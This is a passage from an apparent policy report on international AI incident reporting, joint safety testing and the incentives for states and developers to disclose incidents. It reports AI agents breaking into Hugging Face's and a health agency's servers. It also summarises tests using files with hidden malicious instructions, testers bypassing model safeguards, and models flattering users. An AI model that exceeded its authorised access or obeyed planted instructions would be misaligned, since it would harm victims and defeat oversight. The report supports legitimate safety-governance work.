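The summer's incidents led to several initiatives. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks governments for shared reporting of serious safety incidents and asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set and verify standards. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 leaders among the first signatories and noted that the text is not binding. Nine more countries soon signed, but the United States and China did not, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

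Two days later the UN Security Council heard similar requests. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for rapid reporting and for secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman's list is more practical because it includes the operators, who would have to disconnect affected systems.

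Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete proposal. At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, he suggested a voluntary pilot in which interested countries would share reports of serious failures and near misses. Developers, governments, businesses and other users of AI would provide the reports. Countries would first agree on categories and on what to record, then test secure ways to exchange reports. Finland and Norway promised expert talks but gave no timetable, and they did not say in their statement that anyone had accepted the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

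Wong compared his pilot scheme to aviation, where airlines and regulators learn from near misses. The comparison fits routine information sharing better than urgent warnings. Still, asking users for reports is a real change. Nearly every other AI scheme relies on developers to come forward, but in the July incident the victim was the first to know what had happened.

*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reported that governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. This pledge is apparently the Paris Call for AI Security. Two weeks later, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wanted to require companies to accept its principles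 in order to gain access to markets. That would give them a stronger reason to take part than any UN text does, although he would need the governments of other large markets to agree.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to draw up, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports him saying that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. Mediafax reports that the summit did not seek a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for the framework. Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, governments had made pledges and proposed a pilot, whereas a binding duty to report nuclear accidents came into force six months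 after Chernobyl.

### Two governments or many

Elmgren and Koh chose a bilateral channel partly because two parties are easier to coordinate. Messages are also less likely to leak from a bilateral channel, which matters because a leaked warning about an unpatched flaw helps criminals exploit it. If each government that receives a message has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it within a day, independently of the others, the risk of a leak is 1 per cent with one recipient, about 25 per cent with 29 and about 86 per cent with 195. The 1 per cent is invented, but the risk does rise with the number of recipients.

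One argument for including many countries is that a single incident can have victims in several of them. In the invented message of March 2027, an American developer's agents had entered the servers of at least six organisations, and only two of the servers were in China. The State Department would have had to find the right person to contact about each of the others by itself. If countries reported through a central secretariat, each would need only one line. Connecting every pair directly would mean staffing and testing 435 lines among 30 countries, or 19,110 among all 196 parties to the health regulations.

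A multilateral system can be quick if its secretariat only relays messages. The WHO's alert of January 2020 took days because the WHO had to ask China what was happening and wait for an answer. The nuclear Convention avoids some of this delay by letting a state warn affected countries directly or through the IAEA. The Convention also allows separate bilateral arrangements.

A notification system for AI incidents could combine the two in the same way. The sending government would give each affected country the facts it needs to protect itself, such as the server addresses and the time of the intrusion, using a direct line where one exists. A secretariat would supply contacts for everyone else and send a general notice to all members once the flaw had a fix. The UN already keeps a directory of technical contacts for cyber incidents, so the first version would not need a new organisation. The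 United States and China would have to promise to use it for third countries, and neither has done so.

Without the United States and China, other governments can still pool reports from victims in their own countries, much as European laboratories pooled their filter readings in 2017. One odd intrusion at a health agency looks like ordinary crime, but thirty similar ones in the same month, using the same tools and the same outside storage service, would suggest a common source. Singapore's pilot could collect such reports. Its members would then have to ask Washington or Beijing whether a laboratory there was responsible, and no rule obliges either to answer.

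## Exchanging safety tests between governments and between developers

Governments that pool reports of unusual intrusions still need to test AI models, ideally before release, to learn which ones could have carried them out. Treasury Secretary Bessent expects to exchange "best practices" for such testing with China, so testing may be part of the new dialogue's first practical work. How much each side would reveal depends on whether they share test methods, results, test sets or access to the models.

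### What each kind of exchange reveals

| What changes hands | Example | What the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | How many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use, how graders mark its answers | What the tester worries about, and some ways to get better performance out of a model |
| Results | A score, or a full record of what the model did | What the model can do and where its safeguards fail |
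| Test sets | The questions or tasks, with their solutions | Little if the subject is harmless; dangerous knowledge if it is weapons or hacking |
| Access to a model | An account for an unreleased model, or a copy of its weights | Whatever the receiver can get the model to do; with the weights, the receiver has the model |

The table lists the exchanges from least to most revealing, but the middle two can change places. A test of school mathematics can be shared freely, while the full record of a successful attack may be as dangerous as the test that prompted it.

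A test for a dangerous capability can contain dangerous information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need questions about the steps where an amateur would get stuck, since anyone can look up the easy ones. They also need correct answers to mark against. Together, the questions and answers are a guide to the hardest parts of making the weapon. Testers can instead use harmless tasks that need similar skills, but then they have to guess how well the results carry over to the dangerous ones.

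A rival that received a hacking test could also use it to train a model to hack better. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for each task it completes, and a set of hacking tasks with automatic scoring supplies much of what this training needs. The sender would also lose a good test, because a model that has practised on the tasks may score well on them without being much better at anything else.

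Results can be just as sensitive until the flaws they describe are fixed. In 2025 the American testing institute, CAISI, found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Combined with another attack, they let an outsider take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but a foreign government that received the full results before the fix could have exploited them.

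### What the institutes learned by testing together

Most experience with joint testing comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government testing bodies launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the British institute (UK AISI, 2026). Digital Watch reported that the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as its coordinator.

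| | Late 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | The US, UK and Singapore ran the tests | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; other members contributed | Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Six models, all unnamed |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Prompts on privacy, crime and intellectual property in ten languages; hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |

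The 2024 pilot was meant to be easy. The three teams gave the same model the same public mathematics test, but Singapore's team recorded a score of 89.9 per cent and the American team 96.4. The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the difference to how each team's software extracted the final answer and how much room it gave the model to reason. After corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2 per cent, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

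The gap was wider on the reading test, and it was not caused by a mistake. The American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans had spent extra time on their instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the others gave it basic instructions. If the three governments had agreed to alert each other to any model that scored above 80, only the United States would have sent an alert about this one. Even sharing methods carries some risk, since the better instructions made the model perform better.

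The February exercise tested whether models behave differently across languages. Automated graders, which are themselves AI models, rated most languages about equally. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that human reviewers then found errors in the grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Britain also ran a hacking test contributed by France, its ally, which is a rare case of one government giving another an internal test set.

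By July the institutes had moved on to testing agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving two agents 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were innocent but led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions. The agents passed about 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks on average, whereas the best result in the earlier conversational tests was about 99 per cent. These low scores overstate the danger somewhat, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by using its tools badly.

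The Canadian team found an example of a misleading score. When the task was innocent but the file contained a trap, both agents did better in Farsi than in English because they were worse at following Farsi instructions, including malicious ones. They were no more alert to the trap, so the team expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

In the hacking tests, many failures had little to do with the models. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. One task told the agents to open a file that did not exist under that name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The published report is also inconsistent about which model did worse when the testers made its output more random. The results section says it was Model E, and the list of key findings says it was Model F.

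These teams were friendly and could read one another's records. Two rivals that exchanged only scores could not have found the faulty file name or the software error. A score without its method is therefore of very little use, and a government that wants to rely on a foreign result should ask for a few complete test records, on a harmless subject if necessary.

The exercises relied mostly on public tests and on models whose weights anyone can download. This made the exercises safe, but it also meant they revealed nothing about the most dangerous unreleased models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says the aim was to study methods rather than judge models. The United States did not take part in July 2025, although the hacking strand used CAISI's version of one of the tests. In February 2026, NIST (2026), CAISI's parent body, said the institute would keep using the network's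 discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

### Britain's access to American models

For unreleased models, the main precedent is the arrangement between Britain and the United States, which agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. Britain's institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with its American counterpart. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute access to new models before and after release. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

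The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024, and later OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, as well as Claude's safeguards. The American testers got around most of those safeguards with publicly known methods. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared findings. This is the fullest testing exchange any two governments have publicly described, since it covered methods, results and access.

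Exchanging safety tests became harder in 2026. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an executive order that summer created a voluntary arrangement for the US government to see the most capable models before any "trusted partner". On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers. Theo Bearman, a researcher at IAPS, told the technology news site The Stack that the ban prevented the British institute from helping Anthropic fix the vulnerabilities that worried the US government.

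The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July. Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute beforehand, the first time this had happened with a major model, according to a Financial Times report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no reason. In late September, a British official confirmed that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

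The administration reversed this in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* interprets the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. It adds that two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. If that becomes a binding rule, it would supply some of the domestic reporting that an incident channel needs. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

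Britain is a close American ally with what is probably the best-funded testing institute in the world, and it still lost access to unreleased American models for a time because of a request from Washington. China can't expect better treatment, so such access is not a realistic subject for the dialogue.

### What could be shared with China

China does not belong to the network. MacCarthy and Schonander call its absence unfortunate but do not say whether it ever asked to join. China has taken part in some other international work on AI safety. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023. It did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' commitments there. In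 2025 Chinese institutions formed their own counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. China has since put more diplomatic effort into the UN and the new organisation in Shanghai.

The network has tested models in Mandarin anyway, and Australia ran the prompts in February 2025. In July both automated graders were stricter than the human reviewers in Mandarin, though they were more lenient in most languages. Chinese testers might have been able to explain this, and the subject is among the most harmless in the field.

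Access to models is already uneven. Almost all Chinese models have open weights, so American officials can download and test them without asking, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025, but Chinese officials can't do the same with Mythos. This imbalance weakens any American request for access in return. Still, the two governments could test the same open models now without either sharing anything new.

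The Straits Times reported in November that Bessent expects an exchange of best practices. This is among the safest exchanges in the table, because it covers methods and need not include results, test sets or access. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a similar exchange on three subjects: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output that could damage critical infrastructure. They would add techniques for keeping a model inside a closed environment, which the July break-in has since made more pressing. They would also discuss how to secure open models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, but they would not press China to stop releasing them.

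Research supports exchanging test methods first. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) ask whether different kinds of cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They find that shared protocols and ways of verifying agreements are the most suitable subjects for cooperation. A protocol for running a test fits that description well, but a bank of questions about pathogens could pose all three risks.

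To find out what the two countries already agree on, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues coded 44 policy and company documents in their original languages. They found considerable overlap on system reliability and algorithmic transparency. This is useful for choosing an agenda but of little help in deciding what is safe to share, because two governments may worry about the same weapon and still be right to keep their tests for it secret. The documents also date from April 2024 or earlier, before President Trump revoked the executive order on which much of the American position was based.

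A sensible first exercise would copy the network's pilot, which took about two months. CAISI and a Chinese institute would each test one American and one Chinese open model on a public test, publish their settings in advance and compare complete records afterwards. If the scores differed by ten points, the two teams would have a harmless reason to read each other's code. They could then move on to hacking tests that are already public, and leave biology tests for much later.

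### Sharing between American developers

American developers share more with each other than governments do. In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information they agreed to exchange: flaws in models, such as ways to get round safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break into a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

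The agreement also restricts what a member may do with the information. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security, including detecting attacks, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. A company that learns of a rival's weakness may use that knowledge to check its own models but not, for example, to win the rival's customers. This restriction is one of the agreement's most useful ideas for governments, which have not yet said how they may use information they receive through an incident channel.

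The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and used the results to improve their systems. The Forum also plans to share tools that are too hazardous to publish, and to bring in other developers. The update gives no figures and doesn't identify any flaw that a member fixed as a result. Confidentiality explains these omissions, but outsiders have only the members' claim that the arrangement works.

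The issue brief also distinguishes between sharing, reporting and response, a distinction Elmgren and Koh borrowed for their channel. Response means containing an event while it is still going on. The Forum warns, plausibly, that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. It would leave near misses to voluntary sharing and wants deadlines that "allow for thorough analysis".

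These last two preferences suit the companies that would have to do the reporting. OpenAI waited for a fuller picture before it told Australia about the Medicare breach, and later conceded that this was a mistake. The Forum's worry about premature reports is reasonable for reports that explain what caused an incident, but a first warning doesn't need to explain causes. The Forum's agreement also wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much as the victim in July, because it was not among the companies sharing information.

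### Developers testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. brainai-pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic share findings from joint safety evaluation* (2025) calls this the first time two leading laboratories had published findings from a mutual evaluation. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of the outer safeguards on its own models so that the other could see how the models behaved without them.

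OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. Most models from both companies tended to flatter users.

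The exercise was useful because each company used tests that the other had not built its models to pass. It is weaker as a comparison of the models, because each tester knew its own models best, and tests designed around how one company's models typically behave may be unfair to another's. The models were also already on sale, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased product or delay a launch.

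Outsiders working inside a company could see much more. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Both the Hugging Face break-in and the Medicare breach began with agents running inside OpenAI, where no rival or foreign institute could have observed them. An embedded evaluator with access to the records of internal runs might have found the Medicare breach weeks earlier. The evaluator's contract would then determine whether anyone outside the company heard about it. If evaluators may report only to management, they provide an additional check within the company but no new way for a government to learn of incidents.

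### Law, secrecy and export controls

Competitors that share information have to avoid breaking competition law. The Forum says it designed its procedures to comply. Sharing warnings about flaws is probably safe, since American regulators said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns. Agreeing on when to release a model, or how fast to develop the next one, is much riskier, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products is close to what the law exists to prevent. In his essay, Amodei also calls for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, which would probably need help from legislators.

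Trade secrets are an obstacle even when sharing is legal, because a competitor can learn from a detailed test record how a model reasons and which tools it uses. Commercial disputes can also interfere. Around the time of the 2025 cross-evaluation, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, but said that access for safety testing would continue. The separation between general access and safety-testing access is worth writing into any testing agreement from the start.

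Export controls restrict foreign testers more strictly. Under the June 2026 order, letting a British or Chinese tester query Mythos counted as an export. But American export rules generally exempt published information, so a company or institute can publish a test method for everyone, including China, without a licence. This is another practical reason for the dialogue to begin with methods.

There is no established route between American and Chinese developers. The Forum's information-sharing agreement has no Chinese signatory. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and the accusation in September that Chinese firms had copied American models by training on their output has made even ordinary customer accounts look suspicious. Scientists from both countries meet in the unofficial International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have agreed on red lines such as a ban on systems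 that copy themselves without human approval. These meetings can spread ideas about testing, but they don't give participants access to companies' internal records, and no one is on duty during an incident.

### If governments stop talking

The Forum could keep working through a diplomatic crisis because its members are all American and need nobody's permission to warn each other. Companies could also keep contacting foreign victims. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about its agents' activities, and most such messages need to include only a server address and a time, which reveal little about the model.

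Exchanges that depend on access would probably stop early. In September 2026, a request from the White House put British testing in doubt even though the American and British governments were on good terms. A company that depends on its government for licences and contracts is unlikely to keep a channel to Beijing open against that government's wishes.

Chinese companies face similar pressure. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program used in software worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. This was normal practice among security researchers, and it let the maintainers start on a fix before most attackers knew of the flaw. The following month China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Chinese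 rules from that year let a company tell a foreign manufacturer about an unpublished flaw in its product, but forbid passing the details to other foreign organisations. A Chinese developer whose agent discovered such a flaw could therefore warn the program's American maker, but could not lawfully give the details to the Frontier Model Forum or to a hospital in Boston running the program.

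## Why a state would report honestly or stay silent

When a developer tells its own government that its agents have broken into servers abroad, that government may be the only one that knows. It can warn the country where the servers are, or say nothing and hope that nobody traces the intrusion. Even a government that has promised to send warnings will think about how sending this one could harm its own interests.

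### The costs of reporting and of silence

Suppose officials weigh up a few things. A report discloses something about a model or an open weakness (*D*) and brings blame (*B*). It may also bring help (*H*) and make the other side more likely to report its own incidents in future (*R*). Silence costs nothing unless the other government finds out, which happens with probability *p*. The blame is then larger (*C*), because the other government can complain of a cover-up as well as an accident. Reporting pays when

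*D* + *B* < *H* + *R* + *pC*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than (*D* + *B* − *H* − *R*)/*C*.

Suppose, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, that *D* = 3, *B* = 4, *H* = 2, *R* = 1 and *C* = 10. The disadvantages of reporting then total 7 and the benefits total 3, so a government is better off reporting only if the expected blame for silence is greater than 4. That requires *p* to be above 0.4, so a government that put the chance of discovery at one in four would stay silent.

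| Change to the invented numbers | Reporting pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| A confidentiality rule cuts *D* from 3 to 1 | 0.2 |
| The receiver offers more help, raising *H* from 2 to 4 | 0.2 |
| The receiver reacts harshly, doubling *B* to 8 | 0.8 |
| Nobody expects reciprocity, so *R* falls to 0 | 0.5 |
| Concealment brings less blame, so *C* falls to 5 | 0.8 |

Independent detection raises *p* without changing the threshold. If better logs abroad raise the chance of discovery from 0.3 to 0.6, the government in the first row switches from silence to reporting, even though reporting would harm it as much as before. The chance of discovery probably depends on journalists as well as technology. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links internet access and a free press to faster reporting of disease outbreaks.

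Confidentiality may help less than the table suggests. Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that states often withhold evidence of rule-breaking because sharing it would expose commercial secrets or intelligence methods, and that an international organisation able to keep secrets can obtain this evidence. The organisation can act on what it learns without passing it to the state's rivals. A direct line between Washington and Beijing has no such intermediary, so the details would go straight to the government the sender would most like to hide them from. A confidentiality rule would lower *B* more than *D* because it prevents publicity.

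*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models a similar choice as a signalling game, in which a government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and other countries react to what it reports. In the model, better detection at home may not produce more reports, because a more reliable report also triggers harsher trade sanctions. Something similar could happen with AI, since a log of every file an agent took from a ministry is more embarrassing to hand over than a vague alert.

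Some sanctions also encourage reporting, according to Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*. Countries may limit trade in advance with a partner they expect to hide outbreaks, so reporting an outbreak then does that partner little further damage. China may be partly in this position on AI, because American controls on advanced chips already apply whatever it reports.

### Meningitis reports from Africa

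The best evidence that governments respond to such incentives comes from meningitis reporting. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford. Saudi officials reportedly focused most on travellers from countries where the disease was common, so a government that reported cases could make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens. From 1996, an international group set up by the WHO rewarded reporting by supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

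*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared the reports of 54 African countries. Under the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Once countries could get vaccine by reporting, the share rose by about 6 points a year. Measles reports showed no similar change. Reporting fell much less in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a long history of outbreaks, where a government's claim to have no cases would not have been believable.

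In the model's terms, the Saudi rule raised *B*, the vaccine raised *H*, and the belt countries had a high *p*. All three effects went in the predicted direction. But the WHO introduced a standard method of reporting along with the vaccine, which accounts for some of the later rise, and the authors warn that an observational study can't prove causality. They also measured whether a country reported any cases in a year, not how quickly it reported them. *Concealing Disease*, an analysis of outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014, found that both governments' unwillingness to report and their lack of capacity caused delays.

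### Omicron and the travel bans

South Africa notified the WHO of a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, on 24 November 2021. The earliest South African sample dated from 8 November, according to *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations*. Within days, Britain banned travel from South Africa and several of its neighbours, and Israel, the United States and others followed. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, said in *South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021) that the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". It added that countries where the variant had been found with no recent link to southern Africa were being treated very differently.

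The travel bans caused large, immediate losses. *The political theatre of the UK's travel ban on South Africa* (Mendelson et al., 2021) cites a survey by tourism associations in which 603 businesses lost about 1.5 million bookings in the first 48 hours. Of these, 390 estimated their lost revenue at 940 million rand (about £43 million at the article's exchange rate). The bans also threatened the laboratories that had found the variant. Tulio de Oliveira, a co-author of the paper who directed a South African sequencing centre, warned that testing chemicals were running low, The New Republic reported.

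The bans did little to stop Omicron. By 2 December it had reached 25 countries. According to *Omicron*, a review of the episode, it was already the dominant strain in Britain when the country lifted its ban on 15 December.

South Africa reported Omicron although it had good reason to expect a harsh reaction. Britain had banned flights from the country in December 2020, after South African scientists detected the beta variant, and kept the restriction for 291 days. The model can explain the decision to report if *p*, the chance of discovery, was close to 1. Within two days of the announcement, a laboratory had found Omicron in a traveller who had returned to Belgium from Egypt, so the variant would not have stayed secret for long. When discovery is almost certain, reporting is the better choice under the invented numbers, even with *B* doubled to 8. But scientific habit may explain the decision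 better, since researchers who routinely publish variants do not weigh up tourism revenue each time.

Mendelson and colleagues expected the bans to make other countries less willing to share such news. They were campaigning against the bans, but the meningitis study and older experience give their prediction some support. According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, governments that hid cholera, yellow fever or plague pointed to the losses of countries that had reported. Each punishment therefore raises the *B* that the next government expects.

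An AI channel could face the same problem. If the United States warned China about a runaway agent and China responded by banning all of the American developer's products, other laboratories would see that reporting an incident can lead to a ban. The two governments could agree in advance to limit their first response to technical measures on the affected systems, and to consult each other before imposing wider restrictions. A government under public pressure might break that promise, as several governments went against the WHO's advice on Omicron, but the state that sent the warning could at least cite the agreement when it objected.

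### What the model leaves out

A government is made up of people with different incentives, but the model treats it as a single person. A minister who approves a report is blamed immediately, while the greater blame for concealment may fall on a successor. A technical official may want to send a warning but fail to get a superior's approval. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a study of field epidemiologists, found political and bureaucratic barriers to reporting below the national level, along with shortages of staff and diagnostic equipment. Preapproved messages would help here too, because each extra signature gives someone with a private reason for silence a chance to stop the warning.

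Companies can also hide facts from their governments. A developer weighs the risk of lawsuits and lost customers, as a state weighs diplomatic blame, and if the developer stays silent, its government never gets to decide whether to report. A developer may also choose not to look for incidents. Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that countries are unlikely to search for disease outbreaks that they can do little to contain, especially under threat of sanctions. OpenAI searched its old records for other intrusions only after the Hugging Face break-in.

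OpenAI's next step fits the model less well. It told Australia about the Medicare breach although, by its own account, Australia might never have found out, so *p* looked very low. With the invented numbers, the model predicts silence when *p* is near zero. OpenAI may have feared a leak or wanted to recover some trust after July, or its staff may have thought that a health agency should know about a hole in its server. The model has no symbol for this last motive, which also matters in aviation.

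### Near-miss reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

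The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, decided to collect such reports. Because it also punishes pilots, it asked the space agency, NASA, to run the system, which opened in April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the protections. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as a receipt. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them in enforcement. If it learns of the same violation in another way, it may still record it, but it waives the fine or the suspension of the pilot's certificate under certain conditions:

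- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years;
- the person reported within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached the confidentiality of any other report.

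A pilot loses almost nothing by reporting. If the FAA finds out some other way, a pilot who stayed silent may be grounded, while one who reported keeps flying. Reporting is therefore worthwhile even when *p* is small. The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in the whole of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

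These figures show that many people trust the system, but they don't measure what share of near misses it catches. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the number of reports depends partly on how much people fly. NASA says nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

Two governments could copy little of this between themselves. Removing the sender's name is pointless when only two states use the channel, because the recipient knows who sent the report, and no authority above both states could waive a penalty. The protections also don't cover accidents, while an incident channel exists largely for events that have already caused harm. The arrangement would suit a developer and its own government much better. A federal office could waive fines for any company that reported unauthorised access within a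 few days of discovering it, provided the access was inadvertent. The waiver would not prevent a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI, so a company's lawyers might still advise silence.

### False reports and false accidents

A government could also use the channel to lie. It might invent an incident to make a rival shut down a port's servers, or to see how quickly the rival reacts and which systems it checks first. It might attach malware disguised as a tool for removing malware.

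The receiver has a fairly good defence against invented incidents, because a useful notification contains facts the receiver can check in its own records. If the message lists two servers and a time, the operators can look at their logs before they disconnect anything. They can also ask the sender for a detail that only the intruder's side would know, such as the name of a file the agents left behind. Nobody should run code that arrives through the channel. The receiver should get any fix from the program's maker or write its own.

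An attack that the sender calls an accident is hard to expose, because the logs record what the agents did, not what anyone intended. The receiver can check whether the agents stopped when the sender said they had, whether they mostly took material of intelligence value, and whether they also hit organisations in other countries. These checks are not proof, since a careful attacker could make all three look accidental. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* would have developers from both countries review reports together. They could ask better technical questions than diplomats, though they would be competitors examining each other.

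The receiver can probably learn more from the timing of the message. An attacker that sent a warning before the victim had noticed anything would lose its access, so an early warning makes a poor cover story. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the receiver starts with a 30 per cent suspicion of an attack. It thinks an attacker would send an early warning in 5 per cent of cases, and a government that had a real accident would do so in 50 per cent. After an early warning, the chance of an attack falls to about 4 per cent. If the explanation comes only after the victim complains, an attacker would offer it almost as readily as an innocent government, say in 80 per cent of cases against 90. The chance of an attack then falls only to about 28 per cent.

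Some cases are neither accidents nor attacks. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which an American tribunal upheld a finding that a pilot's violation was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. A developer that let powerful agents run without monitoring would be in a similar position, and its government would be tempted to call the result an accident.

### Whether voluntary reports are worth having

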